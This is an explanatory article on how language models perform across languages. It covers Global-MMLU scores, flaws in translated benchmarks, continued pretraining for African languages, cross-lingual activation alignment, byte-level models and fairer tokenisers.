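The usual measure is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of exam questions in English with four possible answers each. Global-MMLU adds translations of these questions into 41 other languages. Anthropic used it in 2026 to compare its Claude Opus 4.8 with models from Google and OpenAI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | English | 15 high-resource languages | 14 medium-resource languages | 12 low-resource languages | Lowest of the 12 |
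|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 90.3 | 88.1 (Kyrgyz) |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.3 | 91.5 | 91.4 | 88.3 | 83.8 (Yoruba) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92.9 | 91.6 | 91.4 | 87.4 | 82.9 (Igbo) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.8 | 89.2 | 88.2 | 79.2 | 71.9 (Igbo) |

On this test, the medium-resource languages, which include Hindi, Ukrainian and Telugu, are within 0.2 points of the high-resource ones in the first three models. The low-resource languages are still 2.8 to 4.2 points behind the high-resource group.

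Scores varied widely around that average. Opus 4.8 scored 90.9% in Nepali, nearly as high as in the high-resource languages, but only 82.9% in Igbo, where it gave 2.4 times as many wrong answers as in English. Of the twelve languages, the seven with the lowest scores were all African. An independent test, Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark*, uses a shorter version in 16 languages. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 93.2% on it, close to the 92.2% that Anthropic measured over all 42 languages.

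Newer models have narrowed the gap further. Anthropic's developer page *Multilingual support* lists Global-MMLU results for its late-2026 models as a percentage of each model's English score.

| Model | French | Hindi | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.6 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.7 | 98.5 | 97.2 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
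| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97.7 | 96.6 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

Fable 5.2, the strongest of the four models, keeps 98.5% of its English score in Yoruba, compared with 94% for Sonnet 5.5 and 87% for Haiku 5.5, a smaller and cheaper model. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.3% in Yoruba and 92.9% in English, so it kept 86%.

The late-2026 list omits Igbo and Chichewa, two of the three languages in which Opus 4.8 did worst, so the largest remaining gap may be wider than the one for Yoruba. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the previous version, gives an average of 94.0% over all 42 languages but no scores for each language.

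The size of the gap also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers. In the comparison with Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 did 12.6 points worse in low-resource languages than in English. In the February test, which used the highest effort setting, the gap was 9.1 points, because accuracy was 4.6 points higher in low-resource languages and only 1.1 points higher in English. Extra reasoning is the likely cause, since Anthropic found that the same model did about seven points worse on Global-MMLU with reasoning switched off. Speakers of low-resource languages may therefore have to pay for more computation to get equally good answers, on top of the extra tokens that many of these languages need.

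Small open models are much further behind. In *AfriqueLLM*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested several on AfriMMLU, a set of MMLU questions translated into African languages. Google's Gemma 3 scored 33.9% with 4 billion weights and 55.5% with 27 billion, while Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 32.3% with 8 billion. Guessing would score 25%. The strongest models scored more than 30 points higher on Global-MMLU, and the different questions in the two benchmarks can hardly explain a gap that large.

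### What translated tests miss

A bad translation can make a question impossible to answer, and the model then loses points whatever it knows. Suppose that a share *e* of the questions in a language are ruined in this way and that the model can only guess at them. If it gets a share *a* of the intact questions right, its measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-e)\,a + \frac{e}{4}$$

If *a* is 93% and 5% of the questions are ruined, the score is 89.6%, which is 3.4 points too low. The strongest models lose about that much in low-resource languages, so faults in the test could explain some of their remaining gap.

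The results for Fable 5.2 suggest that such faults are rare in the Yoruba questions. The model loses 1.5% in Yoruba relative to English. Assuming it scores about 95% in English and is no better at Yoruba, faults could have ruined only about 2% of the questions. The true share could be higher, because a strong model may recognise the English original behind a poor translation and answer that instead. But the smaller models answered the same Yoruba questions, so most of Haiku 5.5's 13% loss must come from the model.

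Even a perfect translation of a test keeps its subject matter. *LAG-MMLU* (2025), a test in Latvian and Giriama, a Kenyan language, points out that MMLU relies on US English. A model could do well on translated questions about American law and still know little about Kenyan law.

Other tests, such as INCLUDE, use local questions. INCLUDE's come from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. Anthropic reports averages of 87.6% for Opus 4.8 and 90.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, each a little lower than on Global-MMLU. The scores may be lower because the exams are harder, and averages can't show how large the gap between languages is.

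MILU tests knowledge about India in English and ten Indian languages. In results Anthropic published in February, Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.1 points higher in Hindi than in English and 4.7 points lower in Malayalam. All five models compared scored higher in Hindi than in English, and each model's largest drop from its English score was between 3.8 and 5.1 points. These results support the finding that the gap is small for languages with tens of millions of speakers, though MILU doesn't cover any African languages.

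Writing separate questions for each language makes a test more relevant but its scores harder to compare, because one language's questions may be easier than another's. For *Global PIQA* (2025), a test of common sense, native speakers wrote questions in 141 language varieties, and more than half of these questions mention local food, clothing, customs or similar things. A separate part of the test translates less culture-specific questions into over 100 languages. The paper concludes that models still have room to improve at everyday reasoning in many languages.

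In all of these tests, the model chooses from a set of answers. A model that understands a question in Igbo can still write the language poorly. Anthropic notes of its own results that multiple-choice questions may not reflect fluency, grammar or cultural awareness.

### Continued pretraining and instruction tuning

A language model learns by predicting each token of a text from the tokens before it. For a text of *T* tokens, the loss is

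$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Continued pretraining trains the model further on this task, using text mostly in the target languages. It requires a lot of text, but the text needs no labels, so ordinary web pages will do.

Instruction tuning teaches the model to respond to requests. Each training example pairs a request *x* with a good response *y*, and usually only the response counts towards the loss:

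$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Fine-tuning an encoder-decoder speech recogniser uses the same formula, with a recording as *x* and its transcript as *y*, so the recogniser trains on the same task that researchers later test. A text model trained on Hausa news reports may instead be tested on a physics question in Hausa, which the news will rarely answer. The model may have learned the answer from English text, though, so continued pretraining can help by connecting Hausa to that knowledge. Forgetting is also a broader risk for text models than for speech recognisers, because a text model can lose skills such as arithmetic as well as accuracy in English.

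Yu and colleagues used far more data than Zolkepli, about 25 billion tokens compared with perhaps 700,000 words in Zolkepli's 82 hours of speech.

In their results for African languages, the version of Gemma 3 12B that Google had instruction-tuned for general use scored 36.5% on school maths problems, compared with 24.1% for the version without this tuning, but its translation score was lower, at 47.8 compared with 52.5. Continued pretraining on ordinary text alone raised the translation score to 65.8 and left the maths score almost unchanged at 23.8%.

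A second comparison uses two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Earlier researchers had fine-tuned one on 4,060 translated health documents, and Yu and colleagues gave the other continued pretraining. On new health documents, the version with continued pretraining was better at translating from English into five African languages, scoring 58.5 against 47.8 on a measure of overlap with a human translation. The fine-tuned version was better at translating from those languages into English, scoring 68.0 against 57.3. Fine-tuning may have done worse at translating into the African languages because learning to write a language well takes far more text than 4,060 documents provide.

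### An experiment with 20 African languages

Yu and colleagues applied continued pretraining to Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. The main training mix had five parts.

| Part | Billions of tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Text in 20 African languages | 18.5 | 73% |
| Text in English, French, Portuguese and Arabic | 4.3 | 17% |
| Mathematics | 1.1 | 4% |
| Python code | 1.0 | 4% |
| Machine translations, mostly into African languages | 0.3 | 1% |

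The four large languages are included as replay, to limit forgetting. Ordinary English text makes up only about 4% of the mix, or roughly 9% with the mathematics, which is also in English. *BYOL* (2026), a similar project for Chichewa and Māori, uses far more English, in a mix with equal amounts of text in the target language, English text, and translations of that English text.

The text available in the African languages ranged from 5.3 billion tokens in Afrikaans to 92 million in Tswana. Yu and colleagues capped each language at about 1.07 billion tokens and repeated the text of languages with less, using Tswana's four times. Afrikaans therefore got three times as much training as Tswana instead of 58 times as much.

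The next table shows average scores on six tasks, including maths, exam questions and reading comprehension but not translation. The African averages and the gaps are calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Model | African, before | African, after | English, before | English, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8 | 47.0 | 68.1 | 60.6 | 31.3 | 13.6 |
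| Gemma 3 4B | 41.1 | 46.7 | 59.1 | 56.6 | 18.0 | 9.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 56.6 | 57.8 | 76.9 | 71.2 | 20.3 | 13.4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35.5 | 58.6 | 78.1 | 78.7 | 42.6 | 20.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 43.1 | 63.6 | 83.4 | 79.9 | 40.3 | 16.3 |

The gap shrank in all five models, but in some of them part of the narrowing came from lower English scores. Gemma 3 12B gained 1.2 points in the African languages and lost 5.7 in English, so the English loss accounted for about 83% of the narrowing. That share was about 42% for Llama and about 15% for Qwen 3 14B. Qwen 3 8B gained 23 points in the African languages without losing any in English.

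Gemma 3 12B's results look better if translation is included, because its translation score rose from 44.1 to 65.0. The training was therefore worthwhile for translation into Zulu, but the original model is probably the better choice for answering questions in English and a few African languages.

French scores fell in all five models, by 2.5 to 5.2 points, even though the mix had as much French text as English. A 4% share of replay evidently did not fully prevent a language's scores from falling. English held up better in Qwen 3 8B, perhaps because the mathematics and code also provided training in English.

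#### Why Qwen gained most

Qwen 3 officially supports few African languages and started with some of the lowest scores. Yu and colleagues conclude that a model's general ability matters more for this kind of training than the languages it already covers. Comparing model families can't establish this, because Qwen, Gemma and Llama differ in design, training data and much else.

A better test compares two generations of Qwen, each with 4 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues describe them as having the same architecture, but the newer one, Qwen 3.5, supports more languages. Before continued pretraining, Qwen 3.5 was 14.5 points ahead on the African languages (46.0 against 31.5, with translation included). Afterwards it was only 2.2 points ahead (57.1 against 54.9), and it was slightly behind in maths.

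#### What the mix contributed

Yu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to the composition of the training data. Their evidence is strongest in maths. Training Gemma 3 12B only on ordinary text slightly lowered its maths score in African languages, from 24.1% to 23.8%, and reduced its AfriMMLU score from 48.2% to 46.7%. Adding mathematics, code and machine translations to the training data raised the scores to 30.9% and 48.5%. Most of the added material was in English or Python, so the gain in African-language maths came from transfer.

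On the other tasks, the mix made much less difference than the choice of model. With the same mix, Qwen 3 4B gained 23.4 points overall and Gemma 3 4B gained 7.6. Across the mixes tried on Gemma 3 4B, no task's score varied by more than about four points.

#### Languages outside the mix

The gains barely spread to other languages. After training on the original 20, Qwen 3.5 4B averaged 32.0 on five languages outside the mix (Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof), compared with 32.3 before, even though the mix included several Bantu languages related to Lingala and Luganda. When Yu and colleagues expanded the mix to 50 African languages, the average on these five rose to 48.6, while the average on the original 20 stayed at 58.3. *WaxalNet* reports a similar pattern in speech recognisers, where adding languages reduced accuracy only slightly but leaving a language out greatly reduced accuracy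 on it.

Languages that a model already handled well also gained little. Gemma 3 12B's score rose from 41.4 to 54.5 in Oromo but fell from 66.8 to 66.3 in Swahili.

The best of the new models, Qwen 3 14B, scored 52.2% on AfriMMLU after continued pretraining. That is 12.6 points higher than before, but lower than Gemma 3 27B scored without continued pretraining and far below the scores of frontier models on similar questions. None of the new models has had instruction tuning, partly because good examples of requests and responses in African languages are scarce. They need further training before they can serve as assistants.

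### Aligning activations across languages

Another approach is to train directly on a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes as it processes a text. Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025) tried this on Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into features, each ideally responding to one recognisable thing, such as a topic or a grammatical form.

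Sin and colleagues took English phrases that strongly activate particular features and translated them into nine languages with machine translation. They then measured how strongly the translations activated the same features. For each layer *l*, they calculated the difference between high-resource languages and the rest as

$$\Delta A_l = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{high}} - \bar{A}_{\text{med-low}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{high}}} \times 100$$

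Activations were up to 26.3% lower in the medium- and low-resource languages (Indonesian, Catalan, Marathi, Malayalam and Hindi). The paper acknowledges that poor translations may account for part of this difference. A mistranslated phrase no longer has the meaning the feature responds to.

The next step was to fine-tune the model with LoRA adapters to bring the languages closer together. With *u* for the English activation at a layer, *v* for the activation in the other language and *u*_orig for the English activation before fine-tuning, the loss is

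$$|u - v| + \alpha\,\lVert u - u_{\text{orig}} \rVert^2$$

The first term brings the two languages' activations closer together. Lowering the English activation would also reduce that term, so the second term penalises any change in English, with a strength set by α.

At layer 20, activations rose by 87.7% in Malayalam and 93.9% in Marathi, while English kept about 91% of its original activation. Accuracy changed far less, with the Malayalam score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, rising from 26.34% to 27.78%. The English score before fine-tuning was 53.67%.

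A gain of 1.44 points is about 17 more correct answers on a test of roughly 1,170 questions. The margin of error on a single score is about 2.5 points, and guessing would score around 25%, so the original model was not clearly better than chance in Malayalam, and the fine-tuned model's lead over chance only just exceeds the margin. The gain closes about 5% of the gap between Malayalam and English. The main experiments also have no control model trained on the same phrases with an ordinary loss, so even if the improvement is real, the alignment may not have caused it.

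Keeping 91% of the activation in English does not mean that the model kept 91% of its accuracy, or any other particular share. If every feature became 9% weaker, the model might give exactly the same answers, because the features' relative strengths would be unchanged. It might also give many wrong answers with almost the same average activation if a few important features disappeared.

Before fine-tuning, the activations for most translated phrases already pointed in much the same direction as those for the English originals, with a cosine similarity above 0.7 in most layers, yet accuracy in Malayalam and Marathi was close to chance. After fine-tuning, an 88% rise in Malayalam activation came with an accuracy gain of only 1.44 points. Activation was such a poor guide to accuracy in Malayalam that there is little reason to rely on it in English. The study's main results don't include English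 accuracy after fine-tuning, so it is unknown how much accuracy English lost, if any.

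## Text models that read bytes

Before a language model can process a text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens. The same content usually takes more tokens in a low-resource language than in English, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use in that language and can make it less accurate. Some researchers have tried to remove this disadvantage by training models directly on bytes, and others by building fairer vocabularies.

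### Why some languages need more tokens

Most language models, like Whisper, get their vocabularies from byte-pair encoding, which merges the most frequent pairs of adjacent symbols first. A language with little text therefore has little influence on the vocabulary. Lee, Qorib and colleagues (2026), in *Equity with Efficiency*, built vocabularies from a million web sentences in 11 languages, including 604,793 in English and 236 in Lao. A pair that occurred ten times in every Lao sentence would have a count of 2,360, so it would merge after a pair that occurred in one of every 200 English sentences, which would have a count of about 3,000.

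Lee and colleagues cite earlier measurements of the vocabulary of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. On average, the model uses 2.5 times as many tokens for Vietnamese as for English, and 11.7 times as many for Burmese. The table applies these averages to a sentence that takes 20 tokens in English.

| | English | Vietnamese | Burmese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the sentence | 20 | 50 | 234 |
| Price relative to English | 1 | 2.5 | 11.7 |
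| Sentences of this kind in 4,000 tokens | 200 | 80 | 17 |

The price goes up because AI companies usually charge per token. The last row matters because a model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, called its context length, so a long report that fits in English may not fit in Burmese.

Accuracy can suffer too, because the model has to combine more pieces to recognise a word, and the pieces often have no meaning of their own. A fixed number of training tokens also covers less text in the language.

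### Same data, different vocabulary

Languages that a model's vocabulary covers poorly usually also have little training data, so it is hard to tell which causes the errors. Rust, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is Your Tokenizer?*, separated the two in an experiment with multilingual BERT (mBERT), a Google model in which 104 languages share about 120,000 tokens. They chose Arabic, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean and Turkish, whose words mBERT splits much more often than a vocabulary made for the language alone. For each language, they trained two new models on the same Wikipedia text, one with mBERT's vocabulary and one with a dedicated vocabulary. They also made two versions of mBERT itself, retraining only the layer that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

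The dedicated vocabulary did better in 38 of 48 comparisons. In the models trained from scratch, it raised the average share of questions answered exactly right from 64.1% to 67.3%, with gains ranging from 0.9 points in Turkish to 6.1 in Indonesian. Sentiment analysis improved by 1.3 points, and the other tasks by half a point or less.

The amount of data also mattered. Older models that had trained on more text in the language beat the new ones in 18 of 24 comparisons. The control for data was imperfect, because every new model trained for the same number of steps on sequences with the same number of tokens, so models with a dedicated vocabulary saw more text in total. This may explain some of their advantage. None of the five languages is very low-resource, so the effect could differ where text is scarce.

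### ByT5

A model that reads bytes needs no learned vocabulary. In *ByT5*, Xue, Barua and colleagues (2021) tested this approach by changing as little as possible in mT5, a token-based Google model that covers more than 100 languages.

ByT5 has the same total number of weights as mT5 at each model size. In the smallest mT5, the vocabulary takes up 85% of the 300 million weights. ByT5 needs only 0.3% for its 256 byte values, so it has much wider layers, and its encoder is three times as deep as its decoder. In the largest mT5, with 12.9 billion weights, the vocabulary takes up 16%, so switching to bytes frees a much smaller share. The table shows scores out of 100 for the smallest and largest models.

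| Task | mT5, small | ByT5, small | mT5, largest | ByT5, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English comprehension (GLUE) | 75.6 | 80.5 | 90.7 | 90.1 |
| Answering questions, with training examples in each language | 75.9 | 82.6 | 88.7 | 89.4 |
| Finding names, with training examples in each language | 86.4 | 90.6 | 92.2 | 93.7 |
| Finding names, with English examples only | 50.5 | 57.6 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
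| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI), with English examples only | 67.5 | 69.1 | 85.0 | 83.7 |

Among small models, ByT5, which reads bytes, clearly outperformed mT5, which reads tokens. At the largest size, ByT5 was slightly ahead on tasks with training examples in each language and slightly behind on the others. It had also trained on only about a quarter as much text, because both models read sequences of the same length and a token covers about four bytes.

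Wider layers explain only part of ByT5's success. Xue and colleagues also trained a byte model with layers as wide as those of mT5-Large. This left it with about half as many weights as mT5-Large, but it still scored 87.8 on the question-answering task, compared with 85.3 for mT5-Large.

ByT5's largest advantage was in tasks that depend on spelling. When converting South Asian words from Latin letters to their native scripts, the largest ByT5 model had a character error rate of 9.6%, compared with 16.6% for the largest mT5 model. ByT5 also lost less accuracy on corrupted text. When Xue and colleagues deleted a tenth of the characters in the XNLI test, accuracy fell by 11.4 points for ByT5-Large and 18.3 for mT5-Large. This robustness could help in languages without standardized spelling, although random deletions are a poor approximation of real spelling variation.

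The results by language don't show that reading bytes particularly helps low-resource languages. ByT5-Large beat mT5-Large in every language on the question-answering task, while mT5-Large was consistently better on XNLI. Xue and colleagues found no reliable link between the size of the difference and a language's script or amount of data. The length of mT5's tokens seemed to matter more. mT5 tended to do better in Thai and Telugu, where each token covers many bytes, and ByT5 in Indonesian and Vietnamese, where tokens are shorter.

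ByT5's drawback was its speed. It took about a third longer to pretrain than mT5, and in use it was up to 2.6 times slower at converting scripts, up to 6.4 times slower at summarising documents and up to 9.5 times slower on XNLI.

### The byte premium

Byte models apply the same rule to all languages, but the same content still takes more bytes in some languages than in others. In an example from *MAGNET* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), the sentence "Fellow wrestlers also paid tribute to Luna." takes 43 bytes in English and 148 in Telugu, where each letter takes three bytes in UTF-8. A Russian translation, "Другие борцы также отдали дань памяти Луне.", takes 79. All three versions have seven words.

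Some languages need more bytes than others for the same text, a difference called the byte premium. *MoTo* (Altıntaş and Raffel, 2026) cites it as a reason that reading bytes does not guarantee fairness between languages. The premium depends mainly on a language's script, not on how much data the language has. Swahili, for example, has almost no premium because it uses Latin letters. *Rate-Utility Frontiers for Language Encodings* (Ziegler, Krebs and Elliott, 2026) measured translations of the same 1,004 sentences and found that Hindi takes 2.6 times as many bytes as English, while Chinese takes slightly fewer than English. Chinese took 1.7 times as many tokens as English, even with a vocabulary made only for Chinese. Switching from tokens to bytes can therefore help speakers of some languages and hurt speakers of others.

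Byte models can shorten their sequences by grouping bytes into segments, but the premium remains if segments average the same number of bytes in every language. Ahia and colleagues' model, MAGNET, has a separate small network for each script that predicts where segments end. They set each network's target segment length to the average number of bytes per word, which is about 5 in English, 10 in Russian and 20 in Telugu. The table shows the effect on the sentence about Luna.

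| | English | Russian | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes | 43 | 79 | 148 |
| Segments, at 5 bytes each in every language | 9 | 16 | 30 |
| Segments, at 5, 10 and 20 bytes each | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Ahia and colleagues report similar segment counts across the nine languages they tested, with accuracy that was competitive with other byte models.

### The Byte Latent Transformer

The Byte Latent Transformer (BLT), which Pagnoni and colleagues presented in 2025, groups bytes into patches according to how predictable they are. A small model estimates the probability of every possible next byte, and a new patch begins wherever the entropy of these probabilities exceeds a threshold, meaning the next byte is hard to predict. In "wrestlers", the first letter is hard to guess, but the last few are easy after "wrest". A light encoder turns each patch into a list of numbers, a much larger network processes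 one patch at a time, and a light decoder produces the bytes of the next patch. The large network therefore takes few steps on predictable text.

According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the original results, BLT could match the accuracy of a model with Llama 3's tokens while using up to 50% less computation to produce text. It also scored two points higher in translation into English on BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

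This design does not ensure that patches cover equal amounts of content in different languages. If the small model was trained on little Lao text, it will probably be uncertain more often in Lao and cut the text into shorter patches.

### Four methods in 11 languages

Lee and colleagues compared BLT with three alternatives under the same conditions. They trained four models from scratch, each with about 1.5 billion weights, on the same 100 million sentences in English and ten other languages used in Southeast Asia. English made up 89.7% of the sentences and Lao 0.01%. The models differed in how they divided text:

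- Ordinary tokens came from byte-pair encoding, with a vocabulary of about 90,000.
- Parity-aware tokens came from a version of byte-pair encoding that gives priority to whichever language currently needs the most tokens.
- Morpheme-based bytes, or MYTE, replace UTF-8 with another byte code. A program looks for morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "wrestl" and "-er", and gives them short codes.
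- Byte patches came from BLT, with an average length of 4.5 bytes.

To measure inequality, Lee and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists usually apply to incomes. It can be calculated from the differences between every pair of languages. If *c*₁ to *c*ₙ are the average numbers of units per sentence in *n* languages, then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \lvert c_i - c_j \rvert}{2n \sum_{i} c_i}$$

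A coefficient of 0 means every language needs the same number of tokens. The coefficient is 0.47 for the 20, 50 and 234 tokens in the example from GPT-4's vocabulary.

The next table shows the main results. The length column compares the average length for the ten other languages with the length for English. HellaSwag is an English test in which models choose the most plausible ending to a passage, and random guessing scores 25%. Training hours are for a machine with eight H200 graphics processors.

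| Method | Gini | Length relative to English | Training hours | HellaSwag | BLEU from English | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 0.220 | 1.73 | 68 | 54.4% | 13.4 | 12.8 |
| Parity-aware tokens | 0.028 | 1.24 | 87 | 53.2% | 11.4 | 12.2 |
| Morpheme-based bytes | 0.086 | 1.23 | 300 | 44.5% | 14.8 | 13.8 |
| Byte patches | 0.212 | 2.87 | 160 | 44.8% | 10.8 | 11.7 |

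The number of byte patches per sentence varied across languages almost as much as the number of ordinary tokens, as measured by the Gini coefficient, and the gap with English was larger. A sentence in Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil or Thai took 3.4 times as many patches as in English, and 2.2 times as many ordinary tokens. The Telugu sentence about Luna takes 3.4 times as many bytes as the English one, so patching seems to leave the byte premium roughly unchanged.

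BLT also scored nearly ten points lower on HellaSwag than the model using ordinary tokens, and it had no advantage in translation. Lee and colleagues suspect that the small model that places BLT's patch boundaries had seen too little text in the low-resource languages to place them well. They tested only one model size, so patches might still do better in larger models with more balanced data.

Morpheme-based bytes had the best BLEU scores, but training took more than four times as long as with ordinary tokens because the sequences were 3.7 times as long. Lee and colleagues also say this method is best at semantic reasoning, but the evidence for that is weaker. It had the highest average on XNLI, at 42.5% compared with 40.6% for ordinary tokens. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it scored 50.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

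Parity-aware tokens removed most of the inequality, but they increased training time by 28% and lowered scores by 1.2 points on HellaSwag and two BLEU points in translation from English.

### Translation into the smallest languages

The averages combine languages with very different amounts of data. The next table separates the three languages with over a million training sentences each (Chinese, Indonesian and Vietnamese) from the three with fewer than 35,000 (Burmese, Khmer and Lao). For each group, it averages the paper's per-language scores for translation from English, measured with BLEU and with chrF, which compares short sequences of characters instead of words.

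| Method | BLEU, larger three | BLEU, smallest three | chrF, larger three | chrF, smallest three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 30.1 | 1.0 | 50.0 | 14.9 |
| Parity-aware tokens | 22.5 | 2.0 | 39.9 | 19.1 |
| Morpheme-based bytes | 26.2 | 3.3 | 52.7 | 24.9 |
| Byte patches | 18.5 | 1.9 | 34.6 | 20.2 |

By both measures, all three alternatives did better than ordinary tokens in the smallest languages. The scores were still far too low for practical use, even though Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 4 to 10 million sentence pairs in each of the three languages.

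With parity-aware tokens and byte patches, the gap narrowed mostly because results in the larger languages got worse. These losses account for about 90% of the narrowing by BLEU and more than 70% by chrF. With morpheme-based bytes, the larger languages lost 3.9 points by BLEU but gained 2.7 by chrF, and most of this difference comes from Chinese. Since Chinese, Burmese, Khmer and Lao do not put spaces between words, chrF is probably the better measure here, just as character error rate is in speech recognition. If so, both the larger and smaller languages improved with morpheme-based bytes, though the method took a lot of computation.

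The advantage disappeared when the models translated from Burmese, Khmer and Lao into English. Ordinary tokens and morpheme-based bytes both averaged 3.1 BLEU, and ordinary tokens had the highest chrF in all three languages. The alternatives apparently help a model write these languages more than understand them.

### Fairer vocabularies

Foroutan, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding*, developed the parity-aware method. Before each merge, the program tokenises translations of the same sentences and finds the language *ℓ* with the worst compression rate (CR), meaning the least content per token:

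$$\ell^{*} = \arg\min_{\ell}\; \mathrm{CR}(\ell)$$

It then merges the most frequent pair in that language and applies the merge to all the other languages. This changes only how the vocabulary is built, so the finished tokeniser works like any other.

With 30 languages, the method lowered the Gini coefficient from 0.064 to 0.007 without changing the average compression. The ordinary vocabulary was already much more equal than the one in the Southeast Asian comparison, probably in part because Foroutan and colleagues gave smaller languages extra weight when they sampled the text used to build it. Any developer can do this without a new algorithm.

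To check for losses in accuracy, they also trained models with 3 billion weights, using a hybrid vocabulary in which the first half of the merges followed the ordinary rule. Average accuracy rose slightly in 14 of 22 languages and fell slightly in 6, but most differences were within the margin of error. The method makes a model cheaper to use in many languages, but there is no good evidence that it improves the answers. In some languages the models did little better than guessing, so the tests could hardly have detected a small improvement. In Tamil, for example, they scored 31.3% and 32.3%, and guessing would score 31.3%.

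Altıntaş and Raffel built a separate tokeniser for each of 21 languages, each with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens. The combined vocabulary has about 120,000 tokens because many languages share tokens. A program identifies the language of a text and chooses the tokeniser for it. A model with a billion weights did better with these tokenisers than an otherwise identical model with Llama 3's tokens in 18 of the 21 languages, and it kept its accuracy in English. Single vocabularies built on the same mix of languages as the model's training text also beat Llama 3's in most languages, so some of the gain came from matching that mix. All 21 languages have plenty of text online, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a language with less, such as Lao.

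### More computation per sentence

Longer sequences make a model slower but give it more steps to process a sentence. In *Byte Language Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) measured how much these extra steps help. Tokens in their data average 4.6 bytes, so a byte model does roughly 4.6 times as much computation on a text as a token model with the same number of weights.

They trained models of both kinds at many sizes and fitted the loss per byte of text to the curve

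$$L(M,V) = E + A M^{-\alpha} + B V^{-\beta}$$

where *M* is the computation per token (or per byte, in a byte model), *V* is the amount of training text in bytes, and the other letters are fitted constants. They then used the curve to find the best model for each computing budget. Byte models had the lower loss at an equal number of weights, but token models had the lower loss at an equal amount of training computation.

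Most of the byte models' advantage seems to come from the extra computation. When Wang and colleagues ran text through a token model's layers four times instead of once, the model's loss fell most of the way to that of a byte model of the same size. It also answered more questions correctly than the standard byte model. Spelling was an exception, as byte models with about a billion weights scored 99.6% on a test of manipulating the letters in words, while token models of that size scored 76.4%.

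These results are not very encouraging for low-resource languages. At a given computing budget, the best byte models used about three times as much text per weight as the best token models, and these languages have little text. The validation texts were also mostly English, so it is unclear whether the same curves would hold in a multilingual model.

Slow output may be easier to fix, because a small byte model can draft the next several bytes for the large model to check in one step. In a simulation, the large model accepted an average of 9.5 bytes per check, as much text as a token model accepted with the same method.

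### Languages that share a script

Ziegler and colleagues tested whether reading bytes helps a model connect one language with another. They trained very small models, with 6 to 14 million weights, to turn sentences into lists of numbers, so that a sentence and its translation get similar lists. Each model then had to find a sentence's translation among 204 candidates. The table shows how often it chose correctly.

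| Languages | Tokens | Bytes |
|---|---|---|
| English, Spanish, Turkish, Indonesian and Swahili (Latin script) | 27% | 45% |
| Russian, Bulgarian, Ukrainian, Serbian and Kazakh (Cyrillic script) | 34% | 47% |
| English, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese (five scripts) | 14% | 15% |

When the languages shared a script, byte models did much better and took only 1.4 to 1.6 times as much computation to train. Languages that share a script often spell names and borrowed words alike, and a byte model can match the parts that are the same even where the words differ slightly. Across five scripts, byte models had a one-point advantage and took 4.2 times as much computation to train.

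Models that read bytes did worse than models that read tokens at identifying a sentence's topic. In the Latin-script group, the token models scored 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the byte models scored 0.26. Each model had only 701 training sentences per language, so these results may not carry over to large models trained on billions of words.

### When bytes help, and who pays

The best candidates for byte models are low-resource languages that share a script with higher-resource ones and use mostly one-byte letters, such as Swahili. The model can then benefit from similar spellings without needing many extra bytes to encode the text. Bytes also suit small models and tasks that depend on spelling. Byte models are much harder to justify for a language like Burmese, where they need about three times as many steps per sentence as in English. Morpheme-based bytes reduce that gap, but they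 require over four times as much training as ordinary tokens, and nobody has shown that they produce usable translations in such languages.

When a model reads plain bytes, its developer pays for the extra computation and may pass the cost on to users. If the developer charged by the byte, a Telugu speaker would pay over three times as much as an English speaker for the sentence about Luna.

Parity-aware tokens shift some of the cost to English speakers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the same training text took 82 billion parity-aware tokens, compared with 72 billion ordinary ones. The text was mostly English, so English sentences must have become roughly 14% longer in tokens. For Burmese, Khmer, Lao, Tamil and Thai, the average length fell from 2.18 times the English length to 1.22 times. At a fixed price per token, English speakers would therefore pay about 14% more, and speakers of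 those five languages would pay about a third less.

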